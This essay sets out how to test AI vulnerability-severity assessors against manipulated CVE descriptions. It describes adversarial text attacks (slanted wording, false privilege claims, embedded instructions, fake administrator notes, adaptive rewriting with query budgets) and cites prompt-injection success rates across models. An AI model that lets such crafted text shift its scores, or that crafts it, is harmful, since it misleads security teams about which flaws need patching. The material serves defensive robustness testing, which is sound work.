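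The records misled parts of the official process, since MITRE published them, Red Hat rated one Critical and NCSC-NL issued a warning. Their effect on AI assessors is much less clear. Berger warns that an AI agent might search for a function that doesn't exist and then change working code to "fix" it. The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* makes the same argument. Neither reports a case of this happening.

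Red Hat's AI tool *Aegis-AI* could have been involved in the 10.0 score, but no public evidence links it to the score, and an overworked analyst could have produced the same one. According to its documentation, the tool suggests severity ratings and CVSS scores for CVE records and rewrites security text, with a reminder that a human expert should check the results.

EPSS, which is also automated, did process the record. It estimated a 0.5% chance of exploitation, far below the 8.8% cut-off that Jacobs and colleagues used. A team that used EPSS to decide what to patch would therefore probably have ignored the fake. Most real flaws also get very low scores, so the low score doesn't show that EPSS detected the fake.

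### The effect of volume

The SQLite batch was small compared with the number of unfounded reports software projects receive. The best-known example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Ding and colleagues report that by mid-2025 about 20% of the submissions to its bounty programme were low-quality AI output and only about 5% were valid. The remaining three quarters were also invalid, so low-quality AI output made up only a minority of the invalid submissions.

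Maintainers continued to receive large numbers of security reports in 2026. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, who called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were reporting the same AI-found bugs. GitHub's bounty team now requires a working proof of concept, and some other programmes have closed.

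As the share of invalid reports rises, the reports an assessor accepts are less likely to be valid, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose an assessor correctly rejects 90% of invalid reports and wrongly rejects 10% of valid ones. If it receives 50 of each, it passes on 45 valid reports and five invalid ones, so 90% of the reports that reach the engineers are valid. If the 50 valid reports arrive with 950 invalid ones, then 5% are valid, as at curl. The assessor still passes on 45 valid reports, but also 95 invalid ones, so only 32% of the reports that reach the engineers are valid.

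The engineers then have nearly three times as many reports to check and more reason to doubt each one. Berger told The Next Web that a convincing fake now takes almost no effort to produce, while checking one takes as much work as ever. Truesec's *False CVE in Overwhelmed Verification System* attributes the SQLite failure to overloaded organisations that cut corners. That is a security company's opinion, but it fits Coopersmith's explanation that many CNAs trust submitters because they lack the money or access to verify reports themselves.

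The volume of reports also delays the review of valid ones. The security researcher Shubham Shah told Help Net Security that organisations now take far longer to review genuine findings, and that he no longer wants to send his best work to some programmes. If other experienced researchers do the same, the share of valid reports will fall further.

Curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports in early 2026, and by April its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that low-quality AI submissions were no longer a problem. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities had risen above its 2024 level. Ending the payments is a plausible cause, but AI tools were also improving over the same months. Curl was also receiving more reports than before, and Stenberg expects that some projects will struggle to handle even the good ones without more maintainers.

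## How is an assessor tested against misleading descriptions?

Little evidence has been published on misleading descriptions, so a security team that wants to know how its assessor handles them has to test it. The tester takes a description of a flaw whose facts someone has checked, rewrites it to mislead, and compares the assessor's answers to the two versions. The hard part is showing that a changed answer is a mistake, because rewriting the description can also change the right answer.

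### The procedure

1. Choose the decision to test and the direction of error that would do harm. A company that ranks CVE records has most to fear from deflation, while a bounty programme that pays by severity has most to fear from inflation.
2. Collect records whose facts someone independent has checked, by reproducing the flaw or reading the code. Cover every severity level, because a flaw that is already Critical has no higher level to reach.
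3. Write a neutral version of each description and one version for each kind of manipulation.
4. Run the neutral versions several times to measure how often the answer changes by chance.
5. Run the manipulated versions the same number of times, with the same model, prompt and settings.
6. Add an adaptive round, in which a tester sees each answer and revises the text, up to a fixed number of attempts per record.
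7. Report the results separately for each kind of manipulation and each severity level.

The tester also has to decide before the first run which of the assessor's outputs to measure, because they can contradict one another. Dixit and colleagues found that, before any training, the severity level their small model wrote down matched its own score in only 37.0% of answers. Calculating the score from the model's vector made the severity levels more accurate but raised the average error in the score from 1.58 to 2.08 points. The tester should measure whichever output determines the order of the queue.

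A test also needs a rule for scoring answers that contain no valid score. Feng and colleagues calculated accuracy twice, once counting such answers as wrong and once leaving them out. For Llama 3.1 8B with the plain request, accuracy was 19.17% by the first method and 34.59% by the second. If a company's software puts unscored flaws at the bottom of the queue, a description that makes the model refuse to answer has the same effect as a low score, so the test should count it as a successful deflation attack.

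Published scores are a poor substitute for checked facts because scorers can disagree about the same flaw. Feng and colleagues compared the Huntr and NVD scores for four reports, and three differed. One was the e-mail flaw. The others were a command injection flaw, which Huntr scored 9.3 (Critical) and the NVD scored 8.8 (High), and a code injection flaw, which Huntr scored 9.4 and the NVD scored 9.8. The code injection report didn't say whether an attacker could reach the faulty function over a network, so each scorer had to make an assumption about that. A test set should therefore store the facts behind each metric and every vector those facts allow.

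Each description also needs a control version with a harmless change of about the same size as the misleading one. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that score texts so that software can rank or compare them. When they inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage, one kind of search model raised the passage's score 31.2% of the time. Without a control, a tester might blame a persuasive phrase for an effect that any added sentence would have had.

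### Invariance and directional tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted two tests from software engineering to language models. In an *invariance test*, the tester changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer and checks that the answer stays the same. In a *directional test*, the change should move the answer in a particular direction, and the tester checks that it does.

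They tried both on programs that classify tweets about airlines as positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another changed how Google's commercial classifier labeled the tweet in 20.8% of cases. Adding a plainly negative sentence made its rating noticeably more positive in 34.6%. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts this approach to large language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

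Neither test requires a correct label for every text, because the tester only needs to know how the two answers should relate. This is useful for vulnerability descriptions, where even official scores conflict.

A tester can use the photo gallery flaw from the second section for both tests. Its score is 2.7, because an attacker needs an administrator account and can only cause a short crash. For an invariance test, the tester rewrites the report in more alarming language without adding or removing any facts, and the score should stay at 2.7. For a directional test, the tester changes the report to describe a version of the program in which anyone can import an image, and the score should rise to 5.3. This is more precise than most directional tests because the CVSS formula gives the exact new score.

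An assessor that always answers High passes every invariance test but fails every directional one. A developer who tunes an assessor only to resist manipulation may therefore end up with one that ignores the evidence. The code-review models that flagged nearly every file came close to doing this. Directional tests should include edits that make the flaw less severe as well as edits that make it more severe. Otherwise, an assessor that raises the score after any edit would pass.

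### When an edit changes the right answer

It is hard to be sure that an edit to a vulnerability description doesn't change the correct assessment, because the description may be the assessor's only evidence. Edits are much easier to judge in sentiment analysis, where a new place name clearly doesn't make a tweet more positive.

Suppose a tester adds the sentence "the attacker needs an administrator account" to a description. If this is true of the flaw, the edit is a directional test and the score should fall. If it is false, the edit is false context and a robust assessor should keep the old score. An assessor that sees only the description may receive the same words in both cases, so it can't get both right. Counting a lower score as a failure in the second case would penalise it for interpreting the description correctly.

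For such an assessor, a test with false context mostly shows how far a false claim can shift the score, which the tester could calculate from the CVSS formula without running the model, as in the file-sharing example. The test becomes informative about the assessor itself once the assessor can check the claim against other evidence, such as the source code or an independent record. Even then, the tester should report the assessor's errors in reading the text separately from errors in the text itself.

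Slanted wording and embedded instructions should leave the supported score unchanged, or s(x′) = s(x) in the earlier notation. But someone writing a slanted version can easily change a fact without noticing, for example by dropping a condition or turning "can crash" into "crashes". If the tester then counts the new score as an error, the assessor looks worse than it is.

Blind expert review can show whether an edit changed the evidence. The tester gives analysts the neutral and manipulated descriptions in random order, without saying which is which, and no analyst sees both versions of the same flaw. Each analyst fills in the eight metrics and may mark any of them as undetermined. If the two versions lead to the same vector, the edit didn't change the evidence, and an assessor that changed its answer made a mistake. If analysts can determine Privileges Required only from the neutral version,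 the edit removed a material fact. The tester has to repair that pair or report it separately as a test of omission.

Asking people for CVSS metrics works better than asking them whether two descriptions are similar. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) warn in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning. They recommend asking whether the edit preserved the meaning. That question is still a little imprecise for CVSS, because "an attacker on the same network" and "a remote attacker" sound similar but give different values for Attack Vector.

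Analysts also disagree about descriptions that nobody has altered, so the tester needs a baseline rate of agreement. In *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020), two researchers labelled 100 pairs of sentences before and after automated edits. On average, they gave the edited version the same label in 87.5% of cases. Ordinary agreement on that dataset is around 92%, so the edits probably changed few of the right answers. Agreement on CVSS scores is likely to be lower, because many people in Wunder's study changed their own ratings on a second look. So at least two analysts should also score each neutral description.

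If two analysts assess each version, 200 pairs require 800 assessments. A tester with less time can give the analysts every pair on which the assessor changed its answer, mixed with a random sample of the other pairs so that the analysts can't guess which ones changed the answer.

Another weakness of blind review is that slanted wording may mislead the analysts too. Suppose they and the assessor all raise the impact metrics after reading that the gallery crash "could lead to code execution". The edit either added real evidence or fooled everyone. An engineer can find out which by reproducing the crash and checking whether an attacker could control anything in memory. If not, the correct score is still 2.7. But checking the code can't show what a reader could fairly conclude from the text alone, so a careful tester would use both blind review and a code check.

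Researchers who test models on source code can keep the facts fixed more strictly. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), two researchers marked the lines that cause each flaw and kept them unchanged. Software then applied 26 kinds of harmless edits to the rest, such as renaming variables and adding code that never runs, producing 100 altered programs. The researchers used small artificial programs they could compile and check by hand, because automated edits to real software might change the flaw without anyone noticing.

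A tester could mark the sentences in a description that determine the metrics and vary only the rest. This prevents accidental changes to the facts, but it also excludes some of the most important manipulations, since a bounty hunter can raise a score just by leaving out one of the marked sentences.

### Automated edits and their budgets

Writing manipulated descriptions by hand is slow. Researchers have automated the equivalent task for simpler text classifiers since at least 2018, using programs that make small changes to letters or words until the classifier's output changes. A program's *query budget* is the number of times it may query the classifier.

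In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) introduced a well-known early attack on text classifiers. The attack estimates which words most influence a classifier's verdict, then misspells them or replaces them with similar words. They tested it on ten programs, most of them commercial services, that classify film reviews as positive or negative. On one set of longer reviews, it changed the verdict for 65.7% to 100% of the texts by altering 1.2% to 8.9% of the words. Human readers still classified 94.9% of the edited texts correctly.

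As a control, the researchers also changed a random 10% of the words on three classifiers they had trained themselves. This succeeded at most 2.7% of the time, compared with at least 80.2% for the targeted edits. The classifiers withstood most random changes, so a test that used only those would have made them look almost perfectly robust.

Misspellings are a less promising way to mislead a current assessor. They worked on older classifiers partly because those classifiers treated any word outside their dictionary as unknown. Modern language models instead break unfamiliar words into fragments. A spelling checker also corrects many misspellings, and a CVE description full of typos would look odd to the CNA.

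Replacing words is harder to spot, but it often changes the meaning. Morris and colleagues describe a program that changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one and counted the change in verdict as a success. They asked readers whether the edits made by two such programs preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". The average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70. When the researchers tightened one program's rules to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

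Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, reached a similar conclusion. Five people judged each pair of texts, and up to 70% of the supposedly successful attacks had changed the meaning. Herel and colleagues call the share that passes this human check the *real attack success rate*. They were promoting their own replacement for the usual automatic check, but their explanation of why the usual check fails is convincing. That check compares numerical representations of the two sentences, which a model learns from the contexts in which words appear. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in the same contexts, so the check can miss a complete reversal. It could just as easily miss the difference between an authenticated and an unauthenticated attacker, which changes Privileges Required.

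A small edit can also change the meaning a lot. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) ran three existing attack programs on film reviews, and 49% to 67% of the successful attacks changed only one word. In a vulnerability description, one word such as "local" can determine a metric.

People need far fewer attempts than these programs to fool a classifier. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 online workers to change individual words in film reviews, without changing the meaning, until a classifier mislabelled them. Four programs attacked the same 170 reviews. Other people then judged whether each edited review kept its original positive or negative sentiment.

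| Who made the edits | Success rate (%) | Successes that kept the sentiment (%) | Average queries per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8 | 58 | 10.9 |
| BAE | 43.0 | 82 | 292.8 |
| TextFooler | 99.4 | 93 | 515.2 |
| Genetic | 38.2 | 86 | 3,558.1 |
| SememePSO | 100.0 | 82 | 140,956.3 |

The people were helped by a screen that highlighted the most influential words, and the study didn't count the queries used to produce the highlighting. Even so, a limit of 20 attempts would have stopped all four programs but still allowed many of the human edits. The people were also worse at following the rules. Only about 28% of the reviews had an edit that both fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment, so hand-written manipulations need checking as much as automated ones.

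TextFooler's 93% is compatible with its rating of 3.28 from Morris and colleagues because the two groups of readers answered different questions. A review's meaning can change quite a lot while the review stays negative. A CVSS test falls somewhere between the two questions, since the wording can change freely as long as all eight metrics stay the same.

These studies attacked classifiers that are now old. Tamber and colleagues provide more recent evidence on models that, like an assessor, return a score. Their programs could try up to 131,072 edited versions of each text, and simple edits to letters and words succeeded against 93% to nearly 100% of the texts, depending on the kind of model. Training one search model to resist such edits lowered the success rate only from 99.7% to 94.8%, but it raised the average number of edits needed from 63 to 161.

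In a smaller search, with a sixteenth of the budget, the training seemed to lower the attack success rate much more. A success rate therefore means very little unless the search budget is reported with it. Someone who tests an assessor with five attempts per record may call it robust even though 50 attempts would have misled it.

The number of attempts a tester should be allowed depends on the attacker being modelled. A bounty hunter might submit ten reports before the programme stops considering them, but could make thousands of attempts on a private copy of the model. It makes sense to run the adaptive round with both a small and a large limit on attempts, and to report the success rate at each limit along with what the tester could see. A tester who sees the exact score learns much more from each attempt than one who sees only "accepted" or "rejected".

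Tamber and colleagues found that a model that resists one kind of manipulation often doesn't resist another. Training one of their ranking models on inserted sentences cut the success rate of such insertions from 21.1% to 0.2%, but simple edits then succeeded slightly more often than before. This is a strong reason to report each kind of manipulation separately. Larger models weren't reliably safer. The largest of three models in one family was the easiest to mislead with an inserted sentence.

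None of these models scored vulnerabilities, and none had more than eight billion parameters. Many of the edited texts were gibberish that no triager would accept. The success rates don't apply to an assessor, although the lessons about budgets and separate reporting probably do.

### Measures and a worked example

Four measures describe the effect of a manipulation. The table uses the earlier notation, with x as the neutral description.

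| Measure | How to calculate it | Example for deflation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Records that become wrong in the harmful direction, divided by manipulated records that were right at first | 30 of 150 is 20% |
| Signed score shift | f(x′) − f(x) | 9.8 to 6.7 is −3.1 |
| Level-crossing rate | Share of records that move to another severity level in the harmful direction | 9.8 to 6.7 counts, 6.9 to 4.0 doesn't |
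| Change in queue position | New position minus old position, with all other scores fixed | 3rd to 600th is +597 |

The average signed shift can hide a manipulation's effect because rises and falls cancel out. For example, a manipulation that adds two points to half the records and subtracts two from the rest has an average shift of zero. Scores outside the range of 0 to 10 also distort averages. Feng and colleagues found that small models sometimes gave such scores, so they mostly compared rates instead.

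They also found that models missed the agreed severity level by two or more levels on 5.0% to 41.6% of ordinary reports, depending on the model and prompt. A tester should therefore use the assessor's own answer to the neutral description as the baseline for counting level crossings. Using the correct level would mix the effect of the manipulation with errors the assessor makes anyway.

Queue position can change a lot even when the other measures hardly change. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 open flaws share the top score of 9.8. A manipulated description makes the assessor rate the loss of service from one of these flaws as Low instead of High, which lowers its score to 9.4. The shift is only −0.4 and the flaw is still Critical, but it now ranks 200th, behind the other 199, so a team that fixes 155 flaws a month won't reach it this month.

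Tamber and colleagues count a manipulation as successful when a bad text outranks a good one. The same rule would work for pairs of flaws, where a manipulation would succeed if it made the assessor rank the less serious flaw higher. Comparing ranks is useful because scorers can agree on an order even when they disagree about the scores. Huntr and the NVD gave the e-mail flaw very different scores, but both ranked it below the code injection flaw. The tester still has to make sure that the edit didn't change the facts.

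Suppose a company tests an assessor on 200 records with neutral descriptions. The assessor gives the right severity level for 150 of them, so its accuracy is 75%. The tester then rewrites all the descriptions to make the flaws look less serious, and the assessor now rates 30 of those 150 too low. The attack success rate is 30 ÷ 150, or 20%. If the other 50 answers stay wrong, accuracy falls to 120 ÷ 200, or 60%. Someone who mistook this 15-point fall in accuracy for the attack success rate would understate the problem.

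The tester also runs the 150 neutral descriptions a second time, unchanged, and 9 of the assessments become wrong in the same direction. Noise therefore accounts for about 6 of the 20 percentage points, and manipulation for the other 14. If blind reviewers find that 6 of the 30 successful rewrites changed the facts, only 24 count, or 16% before allowing for noise.

| Correct level | Right at first | Too low after manipulation | Too low on a plain rerun |
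|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 40 | 14 (35%) | 2 (5%) |
| High | 50 | 12 (24%) | 4 (8%) |
| Medium | 50 | 4 (8%) | 3 (6%) |
| Low | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 150 | 30 (20%) | 9 (6%) |

The breakdown by severity level is more worrying than the total because the assessor now rates more than a third of the Critical flaws as less serious, and these are the most dangerous for a company to miss. The effect on Medium flaws is barely larger than the noise.

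A plain rerun can hide this noise if the tester looks only at accuracy. Some of the 150 answers that were right the first time may become wrong by chance while some of the other 50 become right, so accuracy may stay at 75% even though individual answers have changed. Within the 150, chance can only turn right answers into wrong ones, so it is better to select records that the assessor gets right in most of several runs than in just one.

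The tester should compare the neutral and manipulated answers with a paired statistical method, because each rewritten description has its own original. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) uses such a method on edited descriptions of programming tasks and also corrects for the number of comparisons. The correction matters because a test with many manipulations and severity levels will produce some apparent effects by chance.

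Noise causes more trouble in the adaptive round. If every record had a 6% chance of becoming wrong on any run, ten attempts would produce at least one wrong answer for 46% of the records (1 − 0.94¹⁰), even if the revisions had no effect. The noise probably comes mostly from a few borderline records, so the true figure would be lower. The tester can measure it by running each neutral description ten times as well. The tester should also rerun each successful text several times and count it only if most of the new runs still give the wrong answer.

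## What does a robustness result tell a security team?

In the worked example, rewritten descriptions made the assessor rate 20% of the flaws too low. That figure describes one version of the assessor, one set of records, one class of manipulation and one attempt per record. The company wants to know whether it can rely on the assessor for future descriptions written by strangers. The 20% figure helps answer that only as long as those four conditions hold.

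### When the model, prompt or data changes

AI developers now publish attack success rates for embedded instructions, and the rates differ greatly even between models from one company. None of these tests involved scoring vulnerabilities, but they show that a result for one model can be a poor guide to another. The table gives figures from one test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. The test used no added safeguards and was run with and without extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it answers.

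| Model | With extended thinking (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70 | 4.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7 | |

If an assessor's results followed the same pattern, a security team's old robustness result would be far too pessimistic after an upgrade from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, and far too optimistic after a switch from Sonnet 5 to Mythos 5. The effect of extended thinking also differed between models. It made Opus 4.8 much easier to manipulate and Opus 5, if anything, slightly harder.

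A different test can also reverse the ranking of the models. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a benchmark that gave attackers up to 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was the best of the four on the first test and the worst on this one, so a team can't choose a model for its assessor based on the model's general reputation for resisting injections.

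Robustness also depends on the software around the model. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Adding web search to an assessor that used to read only CVE descriptions might be a comparable change.

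Prompts change more often than models, and usually less formally. Feng and colleagues found that when they added an annotated example to the prompt, small models occasionally scored the example instead of the report. The data can also change without any action by the company. For example, when the NVD cut back its reviews, an assessor that used the NVD's own score as a check lost that check for most new flaws.

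After any such change, rerunning the saved manipulations shows only whether the old attacks still work. The tester also has to repeat the adaptive round, because an attacker would revise the text to fool the new version.

### No successes in 120 trials

Suppose a tester tries 120 manipulated descriptions and none of them works. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

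p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper about medical trials, applies this formula to side effects that no patient experienced. For 120 trials, the formula gives a limit of 2.47%, and a common shortcut, 3/n, gives 2.5%. Up to about one crafted description in 40 might therefore still work. Getting the limit below 1% would take 299 trials without a success, and getting it below 0.1% would take nearly 3,000.

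In the log study from the fourth section, for example, direct commands changed none of 120 labels, so their true success rate could have been up to about 2.5%. But notes falsely attributed to an administrator changed 68% of the same model's labels, so the 2.5% limit applies only to the kind of manipulation tested.

More recently, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 2.3%.

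The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Ten rewrites of each of 12 flaws also make 120 trials, but an assessor that handles one of those flaws well will probably resist most rewrites of it, so the test contains much less information than 120 unrelated records would. The formula also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what attackers will send, but nobody can sample texts that attackers haven't written yet.

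*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, another medical paper, advises readers of a study that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. A security team should ask the same about a test with no successful attacks, because the tester may have used weak manipulations or ignored answers without a valid score. This doubt remains even when a very large number of attacks have failed. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, discussed a case in which 6,000 injection attempts failed. The formula would put the limit at 0.05%, but Willison warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through.

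### From 5% per attempt to 64%

If a bounty hunter has a 5% chance of inflating a score with each attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An assessor that looks fairly safe in a test with one attempt per record may therefore fail most of the time against someone who keeps trying.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real records differ in how easy they are to manipulate. The table shows three sets of records that would all give a success rate of 5% in a test with one attempt.

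| Chance of success on each record | After 1 attempt (%) | After 20 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% on every record | 5 | 64 |
| 10% on half, 0% on the rest | 5 | 44 |
| 100% on one in 20, 0% on the rest | 5 | 5 |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in data from repeated attempts to make AI models comply with 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank as the formula predicts. The average of that chance over all requests fell much more slowly, because the requests that kept failing were mostly ones with a tiny chance of success per attempt. Llama 3 8B was an exception because the attackers succeeded on every request within the number of attempts allowed.

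Figures for an older Claude model fit the same explanation. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate would have been 38% with ten attempts, close to the reported rate, and 99% with 100, far above it.

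The formula overstated the danger in these cases, but it understates the danger when attackers learn from their failures, because each attempt is then more likely to succeed than the last. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) also considers defences that stay broken once someone has broken them. An assessor seems likely to stay broken, since a phrase that fools it on one record may well work on others. The bounty hunter might need 20 attempts to get the first inflated score and only one to get the next.

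The risk of being caught lowers an attacker's chance of success. If each failed attempt carried a 10% risk of a ban from the programme, the bounty hunter's chance of succeeding within 20 attempts would fall from 64% to 33%. Someone who experiments on a private copy of the model doesn't face that risk. For all these reasons, a tester should measure the success rate at 20 attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for a single attempt.

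### Fifteen flaws against 693

Suppose an assessor scores 10,000 records, and someone has crafted 100 of them to make the flaws look less serious. If deflation works on 15% of the crafted records, the assessor underrates 15 flaws. If it also underrates 7% of the 9,900 ordinary records, that adds 693 errors that no attacker caused.

The 7% assumption is generous, because it is close to the lowest underestimation rate that Feng and colleagues measured for any combination of model and prompt on bounty reports. Their highest rate, 47.9%, would give 4,742 underrated flaws. Both rates include scores only slightly below the agreed one, and many of these errors would therefore do no harm.

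The 693 ordinary errors outnumber the 15 successful manipulations by 46 to one, which is a good argument for improving accuracy first. But the manipulations could still affect more dangerous flaws than the errors do, because attackers exploit very few flaws and nobody chose which ones the ordinary errors would affect. *Automated Trust-Aware Software Vulnerability Scoring via Explainable Feature Alignment* (Mirtaheri, Majd and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the security company Qualys that about 0.91% of the flaws reported in the first half of 2024 were weaponised, roughly meaning that someone had built a usable attack. At that rate, about six of the 693 flaws with ordinary errors would be dangerous, whereas all 15 of the manipulated ones would be if an intruder had crafted their records to protect flaws they were already using.

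On those assumptions, 42 crafted records among the 10,000 would do as much damage as all the ordinary errors combined. An attacker can also choose to hide flaws that affect a particular target.

The comparison changes if the people who write the descriptions have another motive. A vendor that wants to avoid embarrassment might understate the flaws that sound worst, whether or not anyone would exploit them. If those flaws were no more likely than others to be exploited, the expected number of exploited flaws among the 15 would be about 0.14. Attackers who craft descriptions are still hypothetical, so a team can't assume that the 15 are more dangerous. It should find out who wrote the descriptions before it decides which problem to work on.

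### Why a low attack success rate can mislead

An AI tool may resist manipulation because it hardly responds to the evidence in a description. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each CVSS metric, then removed the most influential words from the descriptions. Accuracy on Attack Vector fell only from 90.4% to 89%, and accuracy on User Interaction rose from 90.1% to 93%. The largest drop was on Integrity, from 87% to 80%.

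They appear to have trained separate classifiers on the reduced descriptions, so the result shows that a classifier can reach nearly the same accuracy from the remaining clues, not that one classifier ignored the missing words. Such a classifier might give the same answer when someone slants the important sentence, and a tester might call it robust. But it might also give the same answer when an honest author adds that the attack needs an administrator account. The directional tests in the previous section would reveal this failure. The same problem is more obvious in an assessor that calls nearly everything serious, as most models did in the code-review experiment.

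An inaccurate assessor can also have a low attack success rate, because the rate counts only records that the assessor got right before the attack. Suppose one assessor is right on 150 of 200 neutral descriptions and manipulation makes 30 of those answers wrong, a success rate of 20%. A worse assessor is right on 60 of the 200, and manipulation makes three of those wrong, a rate of 5%. The worse assessor's rate is a quarter of the better one's, but it gives 57 right answers under attack, compared with 120. A team comparing assessors should therefore ask for accuracy before and after manipulation as well as the success rate.

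The attacks used in a robustness test may be out of date. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against a fixed set of injected texts and against adaptive attacks, which revised the text after each result. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the defences that did best against the fixed set had low attack success rates there, but rates of up to 50% against the adaptive attacks. The paper promotes its own defence, which creates an incentive to make the alternatives look weak. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences with stronger attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of the majority had reported success rates near zero.

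A vendor's claim that its assessor blocked every attack in a well-known public collection is weak evidence of robustness, because developers can train a model on that collection and an attacker has no reason to use it.

### When the labels disagree

To count errors, a tester must decide on the right answers, and published severity scores are an unreliable guide. In *The Flaw Within*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023) searched 124,034 NVD records for vulnerabilities with similar descriptions but different scores. Their software grouped descriptions by meaning and type of flaw, then split the groups so that details such as "authenticated user" matched within each group. It found 12,866 records in groups whose scores disagreed.

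The 12,866 scores are not necessarily all wrong, because the count includes every record in a group if even one score differs, however slightly. One of the paper's examples is a pair of Netgear flaws with scores of 6.8 and 7.2. The grouping was also only 79.4% accurate on 1,000 records the researchers had sorted by hand. Still, many scores were about two points from their group's average, which is often enough to change the severity level.

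Records with identical descriptions are better evidence, because nobody has to judge whether the descriptions are similar. Of 8,034 such records, 2,350 were in groups with conflicting scores. For example, three flaws in HPE Data Protector, a backup program, have scores of 9.8, 7.5 and 5.5 but share a one-sentence description, which gives no detail except that an attacker can run code remotely.

Zhang and colleagues checked the original reports and concluded that all three scores were right. The description fitted only the first flaw, and they suspect that an analyst copied it to the other two. An assessor that interprets the description correctly would give all three flaws the same high score, and a tester who relied on the NVD's scores would mark it wrong twice. Those two errors would come from the inaccurate descriptions, not from the assessor misreading them.

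The Privileges Required metric differed most often, in about half of the groups of similar descriptions with conflicting scores. A false claim about an administrator account targets the same metric, so a successful manipulation would be hard to distinguish from the database's usual inconsistency.

People who score vulnerabilities professionally also disagree. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found inconsistent ratings for Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, even for very common types of vulnerability. Nine months later, 59 of these users scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them changed at least one rating. The share of individual ratings that changed may be much lower, because each person rated several vulnerabilities. For example, if everyone rated four and the changes were independent,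 a 25% chance of changing each rating would produce the 68% figure.

Wunder and colleagues also cite an older survey in which 38% of participants' severity ratings differed from the NVD's. An assessor as good as those participants would appear to be 62% accurate. The survey used an earlier version of CVSS and covered different vulnerabilities, so 62% isn't an upper limit for today's assessors. But it makes the best prompted result on bounty reports, 49.58%, harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how many of the remaining mismatches are model error and how many reflect disagreement that no model could avoid, since no benchmark records several independent scorers' ratings of the same report.

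Huntr and the NVD disagreed on three of the four reports, so whether a lower score is a harmful deflation or a correction can depend on which of them supplies the label. For the e-mail flaw, Claude Opus 5.5 lowered its score from 6.1 to 4.2 when given the restructured report. This increased its error from 2.0 points to 3.9 against Huntr's score of 8.1, but reduced it from 2.6 to 0.7 against the NVD's 3.5.

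When qualified scorers disagree, a tester can choose to count an answer as wrong only if it falls outside the range of scores they would defend. For the e-mail flaw, that range might run from 3.5 to 8.1, and neither of the model's scores would count as an error. But a manipulation could then move the score by more than four points without counting as a success. The signed score shift would still capture that change, because it compares two answers from the same assessor and needs no label. When labels conflict, a tester can therefore report that a rewrite lowered the score by 1.9 points, but not that the lower score is wrong.

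### Average case or worst case?

An average-case figure measures how well an assessor performs on the mix of descriptions it normally receives. A team can use it for planning, to estimate how many flaws the assessor will underrate each month and how many false emergencies it will create. Most people who write descriptions are presumably honest, so an improvement on ordinary text helps with nearly every record. The figure also becomes more reliable as the tester adds records.

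Worst-case figures are harder to obtain, because a tester can't try every text an attacker might submit. The reported worst case is only the worst result the tester found. A tester who gives up early will report a better figure than one who works hard, so companies' figures are hard to compare. A team that concentrates on this figure might also make the assessor so sensitive to signs of manipulation that it overstates the risk in honest reports.

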